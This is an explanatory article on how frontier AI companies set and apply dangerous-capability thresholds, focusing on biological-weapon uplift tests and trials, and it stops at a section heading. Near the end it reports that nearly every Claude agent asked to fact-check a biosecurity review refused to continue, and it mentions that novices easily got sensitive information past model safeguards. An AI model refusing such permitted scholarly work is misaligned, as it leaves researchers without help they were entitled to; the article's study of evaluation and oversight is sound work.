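# Who sets the dangerous capability thresholds for frontier AI, and with what expertise

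## What a dangerous capability threshold is and who decides that one is crossed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and only a few companies build them. Since 2023 most of those companies have published safety frameworks, which state in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to continue training, without stronger protections. Each of these abilities is a capability threshold. In a typical example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help that novices could have had from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has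 safeguards in place. A higher level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it said it would respond to a Critical model by halting further development until it had.

Older industries more often use a risk threshold, a level of expected harm that somebody has judged unacceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly chance of death of about one in 10,000 as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. A capability threshold doesn't specify a probability of harm. Whether a model that could help a novice leads to a death depends on how many novices try, whether the protections hold and how quickly the police notice. OpenAI comes closer to a risk threshold by defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds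 of billions of dollars in economic damage, but the definition doesn't include a maximum acceptable probability.

Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its maker shows otherwise. Compute is easy to count and a company knows the figure early, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Regulators use it mainly to decide which companies must test their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the legal compute thresholds and a much lower statutory level of harm than the company's Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on compute thresholds.

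### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed that companies tie their protections to capabilities in this way. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates its first Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and set up the Safety Advisory Group that still reviews its models. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

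Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including these three, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to state thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to set them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. Nobody defined a trusted actor or said how much weight the input should carry. The three companies had already written their first thresholds when they signed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

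### Five steps from a feared harm to a decision

Getting from a feared harm to a decision about a particular model takes five steps. First, people decide what level of harm matters. Second, they describe the ability that would make that harm possible, and this description is the capability threshold. Third, they build a test of the ability. Fourth, they choose a cut score, the test result at which the company says the threshold may have been reached. Fifth, somebody rules on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

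Much can go wrong in setting and applying a threshold. Suppose a company worries that its model will help people forge banknotes. It decides that the harm to prevent is $100 million of forged notes a year. It defines the threshold as "the model enables a person with basic printing experience to make notes that shop staff accept". Its engineers write 100 multiple-choice questions about paper, ink and presses, and count a score of 80 or more as crossing the threshold. The model scores 78, and a committee rules that it has not crossed the threshold.

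The company may have set the level of harm too high. The central bank may know that shops begin to refuse cash once forgeries reach $10 million, an amount that a few hundred hobbyists could produce. The company would then have been guarding against large gangs when it should have been considering hobbyists too, and every later step would be based on that mistake.

The wording may focus on the wrong people. Professional printers already own presses and may lack only knowledge of the security features. A model could then be dangerous in their hands long before it could guide an amateur through the whole job, and the company would react too late.

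The test may measure the wrong thing. If amateurs fail because running a press takes practice, a model can answer 95 questions correctly and still not help them, so the test raises the alarm too early. A written test also misses a model's ability to diagnose a spoiled print from a photograph, so it raises the alarm too late for a model that can do this.

Suppose that the cut score of 80 was only a round number, that no working printers were given the questions, and that they would have averaged 72. A model that scored 78 would then fall below the cut score despite doing better than the average printer. Chance also affects the result. A model that would answer 80 per cent of all such questions correctly will typically score within about four points of 80 on any set of 100, so a score of 78 gives almost no reason to think that the model falls short.

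The last step is to rule on whether the model has crossed the threshold. The model scored 78 out of 100, but 15 of the 22 questions marked wrong were ones it had refused to answer. It got 92 per cent of the other 85 right. A committee that knew this would probably rule the threshold crossed, but one that saw only the total score would not. A committee with a launch planned for the following week might also rule that it was not crossed, even if it knew about the refusals.

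The companies know about most of these problems. OpenAI tries to get around refusals by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model could do with better tools and prompting. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin to allow for imprecision. It required the company to test early enough that a model trained with six times the compute would still fall short of the threshold. A year later Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best answers from a model. It dropped the fixed margin because, it said, the science of testing could not yet support one.

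Cut scores go by other names in the companies' documents. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert assessments as well as scores. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk remains acceptable, the company may move the threshold as part of its response. This is reasonable if the cut score was too low, but it also means that the cut score cannot serve as an independent check on the ruling, since the people making the ruling can change it.

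Many of the tests in use are rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model lacks an ability but a high score does not show that it has it. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some evaluations can help to rule out a threshold but cannot establish that a model has reached it. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and many tests become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the test to tell them apart. The decision then rests on judgement. OpenAI describes its rulings as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", Google DeepMind expects "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

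### Which experts can judge which step

If rulings rest on judgement, it matters whose judgement it is. Machine learning engineers know how to get the best performance out of a model, whether it saw the test questions during training, and how much its scores will vary. They are the right people to run a test and estimate its error, but they aren't trained to know what stops a beginner from succeeding in a laboratory.

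Domain scientists, such as virologists, chemists or nuclear physicists, can judge whether a threshold's wording describes the real obstacle to causing harm and whether the test measures it. They tend to know less about the model. A virologist can identify the procedures that defeat beginners but not know whether a model that failed last week would succeed with a longer prompt and a search tool. OpenAI warns that its outside domain experts "may not necessarily be AI experts". Setting the cut score, the test result at which a threshold counts as crossed, requires engineers to judge the noise in the score and domain scientists to judge what it means in human terms. A gap between the two groups probably does the most damage at this step.

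Red teamers probe a model by acting as an adversary would. Their findings matter to both the test and the ruling on whether a threshold is crossed, because they can show that a model does more under determined pressure than its score suggested, or that its protections fail. Unlike a rule-out test, which is more conclusive when the model does poorly, red teaming is more conclusive when the red teamer succeeds. A failed attempt shows only that this person did not manage it in the time they had.

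Government security officials know which groups have attempted such attacks, and with how much money and skill. This puts them in a good position to judge how a threshold describes the attacker, such as a "novice" in one threshold and a well-funded team in another. For nuclear risk, they may be the only people who can write the test. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk as a full category in 2025, partly because weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and said it would consult national security officials about how to assess the risk.

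Expertise in virology or engineering can't settle what level of harm is acceptable, including how many deaths are too many and how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Elected lawmakers and the officials they appoint have a claim to decide this that the other groups lack. That claim rests more on legitimacy than on knowledge, and few of them could judge a test or a cut score.

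Automated AI research is an exception because the engineers who build the model are also the scientists in the field, so they understand the danger. But they have a conflict of interest, since they work for the company whose model is being judged.

### Who writes, advises and rules

The formal roles are easier to establish than the informal ones. The table lists the formal roles under the latest published version of each framework, which for Anthropic is version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

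| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who writes the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends changes; leadership decides | The company, from its own analysis of how a model could lead to severe harm |
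| Who advises | Internal specialists, who draft the risk assessment; other staff; usually some outside parties | The Safety Advisory Group, which may ask for outside opinions | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
| Who rules | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and the Trust must also approve | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body approves wide release |

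Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the company's scaling policy, interprets it and proposes changes to it. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. The officer therefore helps write the thresholds, interpret them and decide whether they have been crossed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission, ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. But both must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

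OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly, but its advisers have little power. Its Preparedness Framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group reviews test results, decides whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, or act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision afterwards, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI introduced a governance framework in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The company's legal department oversees changes to the governance framework.

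These arrangements may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants to require before training continues. Who does the underlying work is also disputed. In an earlier account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave its preparedness team the job of identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI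 disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, a designated internal body must review and approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. This approval concerns release and comes after the decision on whether the model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

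The three companies' promises to involve outside experts differ mostly in wording. Google DeepMind will involve them "as needed", and external parties more generally "where required or appropriate". OpenAI will bring in third parties to test a model if it decides the model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available, and its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent opinions. Anthropic says it will usually ask trusted outside parties to comment on its Risk Reports.

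Only Anthropic also names conditions that make outside review compulsory. It must obtain a full review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The Trust can demand a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's commitment is the strongest of the three, but a report on a model with dangerous biological abilities would not trigger the compulsory review on that ground alone. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in evaluating AI models for dangerous capabilities. It may divide a report among reviewers by subject, but it does not have to include a virologist or a chemist.

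Companies often consult outside experts more than they have promised to. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams. Such experts can change a company's mind, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives them a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could also stop consulting them before most of these decisions without breaking a promise.

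### Miscalibrated and unfalsifiable thresholds

A threshold can fail by being miscalibrated, which means it is triggered well before or well after the danger it stands for, as in most of the banknote examples. Anthropic has conceded one such error. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter protections. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had concluded that the abilities it had described, at the levels it had first considered, did not require those protections.

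A threshold is unfalsifiable if no agreed, checkable result would show that a ruling on it was wrong. Such a threshold may be in exactly the right place, but nobody outside the company could find out, so nobody could correct it if it were miscalibrated. A threshold can become unfalsifiable in four ways, each for a respectable reason.

A company can set a threshold without naming the test that will decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's original policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. Since October 2024 it has instead asked staff to argue from all the evidence, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests change often. In the current version, Anthropic states that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This accurately reflects the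 science, but it means that a critic who disagrees with a ruling cannot point to a result that Anthropic had agreed would settle the matter. OpenAI does commit to cut scores in advance, but a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers must look for them in the reports published with each model.

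A company may keep its test secret, or a government may do so on the company's behalf. Publishing the questions could help somebody build a weapon, and a secret test may still be excellent. But even if a physicist with the right clearance knew that a ruling was mistaken, the public would still have to rely on the word of the company and the government.

A company may change a threshold's wording after a model has met the threshold. First attempts at a threshold are often poor, and a ban on revisions would lock in the mistakes. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026 and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. It records every change with a short reason and has published marked-up comparisons for several versions. Whether a revision corrects a mistake or evades the threshold depends on when the company makes it and whether the company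 also reports how the model would have fared under the old wording.

A company may also rule only that it "cannot rule out" a crossing, and switch on safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI says that it has treated models as over a threshold on this basis, even without direct evidence that they were. This policy is hard to fault, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for the harm. But the ruling gives almost no information about the model. It describes the company's evidence at the time, so it would still have been correct if the model later turned out to be harmless. More testing can replace it with a claim that others can check. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, after further tests, the company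 ruled in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

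## Known biological weapons: from expert tests to precautionary safeguards

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each turned on extra safeguards against biological misuse, and each said it had not established that its model needed them. Both companies were applying their thresholds for known weapons. Anthropic now calls its threshold CB-1. OpenAI's equivalent is the High level in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind's is "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons.

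### Three wordings of one threshold

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' wordings and concluded that they have the same general meaning: a model crosses the threshold if it gives a lot of help to people of modest ability who want a known weapon. The details differ more than this conclusion suggests.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
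|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to add expected harm |
| Compared with what | No date in the threshold; tools of 2023 in the 2025 tests | Tools of 2021 | No date in the threshold |
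| To do what | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Create a known threat | Carry out "reference scenarios" |
| How severe | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No separate level for this threshold | Harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's threshold covers only creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. A model that could help a graduate make a known agent but not spread it would therefore be High at OpenAI but might stay below CB-1 at Anthropic. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources, not their training. Anterola and colleagues think this implies a similar level of expertise, but that is doubtful because an unemployed microbiologist has a lot of expertise despite having few resources, and a rich amateur has little expertise.

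How much of a model's help counts as new depends on the baseline it is compared with. Some companies use the tools available in a fixed year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body to which the large AI companies belong, explains that if each model is compared only with the tools available at the time, every new model may seem to add little while the total help available keeps growing. A fixed year avoids this but, according to the brief, may become too rigid as the world changes. The brief also notes that every company qualifies the help with an ambiguous word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves each developer to judge for itself how much help is too much.

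Anthropic used to word its threshold more exactly. The policy in force at the time of its 2025 decision compared what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The comparison covered attackers with funding and up to a year to prepare, but no specialised expertise at the start. The one-sentence threshold in Anthropic's current policy omits both the year of preparation and the 2023 baseline.

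Biosecurity specialists had more influence on how companies think an attack would unfold than on how they word the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) credits people from the consulting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and a wider meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum. They advised that making biological weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually involves one or more bottlenecks. A model would therefore help more through long, repeated conversations than through single facts. Following this advice, Anthropic aimed its safeguards at people trying to extract help over many exchanges. To test GPT-5, OpenAI used a breakdown of the stages of an attack produced by the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

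### The Claude Opus 4 trial

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy required for any model over the threshold. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, which could show that the model was below the threshold but not that it was above it. One of the few that could have produced evidence that the model had crossed the threshold was an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.

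Anthropic ran the trial itself. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic reported the two model groups' results as multiples of the internet-only group's score, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

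Anthropic had two cut scores for the multiple. It considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 or below and expected "significant additional risk" at 5 or above. Opus 4 scored 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged this too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

The two multiples first appeared in the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, where Anthropic attributed them to "further threat analysis" of what would matter in a "real-world" trial. It then applied similar figures to a written exercise, which it called a much weaker proxy for such a trial, and described this choice as conservative. Anthropic said its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, but it did not publish the model or name the people who supplied its inputs. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research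 centre GovAI, shows that such a calculation can be made public, setting out a simple model that converts uplift results into expected deaths.

The upper multiple, five times the control group's 25 per cent, required a score of 125 per cent, so no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant risk unless the rubric allowed scores above 100. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, their review of the companies' tests for the research institute Epoch AI. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut score, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this meant a gain of 80 points, it was also out of reach, since it required a score of 105 per cent. It may instead have meant the average score of 80 per cent that Anthropic had registered in advance for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial as a sign of ASL-3 abilities. In that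 case Opus 4 was 17 points short. The lower multiple of 2.8 required a score of 70 per cent, which Opus 4 missed by seven points.

With so few participants, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. Anthropic gives the averages for the Opus 4 group and the group without a model as plus or minus 13 points each, but doesn't define that figure beside the scores. If it is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around their group's average, then with nine people in a group the average has a standard error of 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 points. The ratio of the two averages is affected by the error in both, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 4, and there would be roughly a three in ten chance that the true multiple was above 2.8. If the 13 points are already a 95 per cent margin on each average, the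 interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.3 and includes both cut scores. Either way, the trial showed fairly clearly that Opus 4 improved the plans, but not whether the true multiple was above or below 2.8.

Grading was another source of error. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure fell to 1.53 when Deloitte updated its rubric. The rubric change alone lowered the figure by more than a quarter, whereas Opus 4 was only about a tenth below its cut score.

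A multiple of a partial score is also hard to interpret. Every participant made at least one critical failure, with or without Claude, so nobody in any group produced a plan that would have worked. Someone who got 63 per cent of the steps right may be much closer to a working plan than someone who got 25 per cent right, or both may be blocked by the same step. Biologists could tell which only if they had seen the rubric and the plans.

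Other tests gave Anthropic more reason for concern. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process, though the model still did poorly in others. They used no fixed cut score and gave their judgement in a written report. Some outside red teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. SecureBio and Deloitte had also helped build a set of long virology tasks. A score below 50 per cent would rule out a model having reached the threshold, and a score above 80 per cent would show that it had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 69.7 per cent. CB-1 and its predecessor also cover chemical weapons, but Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes.

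Despite its faults, Anthropic's trial gave outsiders more to examine than its competitors did. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind as of July 2025. Ho and Berg mention one other, which Meta ran on its older Llama 3 model.

### What virologists' questions measure

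SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the most influential written test in this area. Test takers must explain how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, often with a photograph to interpret. SecureBio meant the questions to be practical and impossible to answer by searching the internet. Many require tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up from experience and rarely write down.

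Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on test questions within their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8 per cent. In comparisons with individual virologists, on questions chosen to suit each one, o3 beat 94 per cent of them. The low human score is partly due to the marking. In the version that Anthropic uses, each question comes with several statements, and a person who misjudges one gets no credit for the rest, so a virologist who scores 22 per cent may still know a good deal about most of the questions.

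Anthropic worked with Deloitte's specialists to collect its own human scores on part of the test, and found that experts did well only within their own subfields. It therefore set its cut score at expert-level performance across all the subfields, which no individual virologist achieved. Anthropic ruled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safely below the biological threshold even though the model had already passed the human average.

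Scores have continued to rise. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its Mythos Preview model, gives figures of 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4 per cent for Mythos Preview. The test can still distinguish between models, unlike LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions that Anthropic declared saturated in early 2025. But comparing models with people is now of little further use, because once a model scores twice as high as the specialists, a biologist can't tell from another ten points how much more a beginner could do with it.

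### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 to find out whether models that beat virologists on written tests would help beginners in the laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

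The models made no measurable difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of the people with models finished the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, or four people against five in groups of about 77. It also found no significant difference in any individual task. However, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models did better at 16 of 17 smaller steps, although not by a statistically significant margin.

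Anthropic derived its multiples for a real-world trial, so they suit Active Site's study better than the written exercise. The ratio of the study's two completion rates is about 0.8, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3 because so few people finished. The trial therefore gives good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't multiply a novice's chance of finishing by five, but it can't firmly exclude a multiple of 2.8. A trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a multiple of 2.8, and more than 300 in each to have the same chance of detecting a doubling.

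Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar but much smaller laboratory study that the company ran in 2024, in which some of the eight participants had Claude. The study found no evidence of uplift, mainly because everyone did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, including those with only the internet. With so few participants and hardly any failures for Claude to prevent, it could not have detected much.

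Results are quite different when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which the data company Scale AI published in 2026, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

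A newer planning exercise at Anthropic gave a result closer to the one for Opus 4. According to the same online summary, average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, a ratio of about 2.5. Plans by people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. The exercises may have used different rubrics, so the similar ratios don't show that uplift stayed the same between 2025 and 2026.

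### The dispute over tacit skill

Sceptics think written tests overstate the danger because they leave out the hardest part. Much laboratory skill is physical, and people learn by practice how to handle cells or tell by sight when a reaction is ready. A multiple-choice question about a spoiled experiment skips the earlier steps, which somebody must first carry out well enough to reach that point. An attacker also needs equipment and somewhere to work unnoticed. On this view, a fourfold gain in accuracy at a computer is compatible with no gain in a laboratory, which is roughly what the 2025 and 2026 trials found. In a METR (2026) post, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial describes it as a test of this gap between expert-level scores and what novices can do.

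Others think the laboratory trials understate the danger. Eight weeks is much less than the year Anthropic once allowed its imagined attacker, and volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker. Volunteers may also use the models badly, as novices did in the computer-based trial, where the same kind of model often did better working alone. A later model that gives clearer instructions or asks the user for photographs might help more even if it knows no more virology. Laboratory evidence also arrives late. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models.

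Ho and Berg take a middle position. They doubt that physical skill is as decisive as the sceptics claim, because virologists who discuss these risks treat it as one obstacle among several. They also point out that laboratory trials can overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Trials can overstate it by providing a furnished laboratory, which removes an obstacle a real attacker would face, or by using tasks that are too simple. They can understate it because real attackers may have more time and motivation than participants.

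Anthropic took its eight-person study as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many people believe. Active Site's trial weakens that reading, because more than nine in ten participants failed to finish whether or not they had a model. Most people may be able to carry out basic procedures but not a long series of them, because a series offers many more chances to fail. The trial doesn't show how much poor manual skill, the time limit and poor decisions each contributed to the failures. This matters for setting a threshold, because a better model could correct poor decisions but could do little about the other two.

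On the evidence so far, the written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a novice in a laboratory. The same may not be true of models released since, which score higher and can do more of the planning themselves. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the Active Site trial with a current model and more participants. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* said that if such a repeat found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

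### Acting without a finding

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without waiting for laboratory evidence. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to apply the stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, said that it was still studying whether the model needed them, and reserved the right to remove them if it did not.

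Anthropic had decided on the protections before it had the results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in the year, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected the first version to have faults that would take time to fix. The uplift trial still had some bearing on Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the older protections after novices gained less from it. But the trial could hardly have changed the decision on Opus 4. A multiple of 1.5 might have led Anthropic to state more confidently that the model was below the threshold, but the company had already planned to protect it.

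OpenAI took the same approach that summer. In April 2025 it had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry when it launched in July, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. In both cases OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026. Google DeepMind, by contrast, assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as not having reached CBRN uplift level 1.

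The choice was reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI, since a mistaken alarm would only waste some computing power and annoy some customers. The safeguards on Opus 4 were mainly separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of biological information, along with stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic expected these filters to raise its computing costs only moderately. Ho and Berg found the evidence of danger weak, but they thought the company was largely justified because the evidence of safety was also weak.

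Active Site's result, which came from models of the right generation, is the best candidate so far for evidence that the 2025 safeguards were unnecessary. But Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and the result doesn't contradict that, because its margin of error reaches about three. By the time the result appeared, the company also had more capable models to protect.

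A year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, in an April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 quoted by Anterola and colleagues. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same online summary, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" by Mythos Preview that month. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said this was uncertain. In its July 2026 policy, the company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections in any case. Whether a particular model has crossed CB-1 therefore makes less practical difference at Anthropic than in 2025, and the company has less reason to pay for a trial that would settle the question.

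### Better reports and better tests

To judge such rulings, outsiders need to know what the company measured and what would have changed its mind. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A company that follows the standard states which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It explains how the testers created the grading criteria and how well human graders agreed, describes the people who supplied the comparison scores, and gives the uncertainty in the results. It also states what evidence would falsify its conclusion, whether it registered this in advance, how long it spent interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

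For Opus 4, several of these requirements would have shown readers what "± 13" meant, how much Deloitte's graders differed and, most usefully, what multiple would have persuaded Anthropic that the model was below the threshold, given that 2.53 did not. If publishing details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Anthropic already shares its complete assessment with its outside testers, so this would be a small extra step.

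The standard's main criteria apply to question-and-answer tests like the virology one. It gives only preliminary guidance for uplift trials, although the uplift trial came closest to measuring CB-1 itself. The standard also covers how well a company reports a test, not whether the test is sound or the results support the conclusion. A company could comply fully while using questions that have little to do with a novice's chance of success.

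Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, takes up that second problem. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers to ask what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. The review brings together written tests, laboratory trials, safeguards and the companies' own frameworks, which is useful because the people who write virology questions, run laboratory trials and set thresholds mostly publish separately. A review can show which steps between a test score and actual harm nobody has measured, but it can't supply the missing measurements. It also leaves open how much uplift a company should tolerate.

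Precautionary safeguards also hindered Turner's own work. He had a group of Claude agents check the claims in an early draft against the papers it cited. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused to continue because the subject was biosecurity, so he finished the checking by hand.

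## Novel biological and chemical weapons: a threshold reworded in 2026

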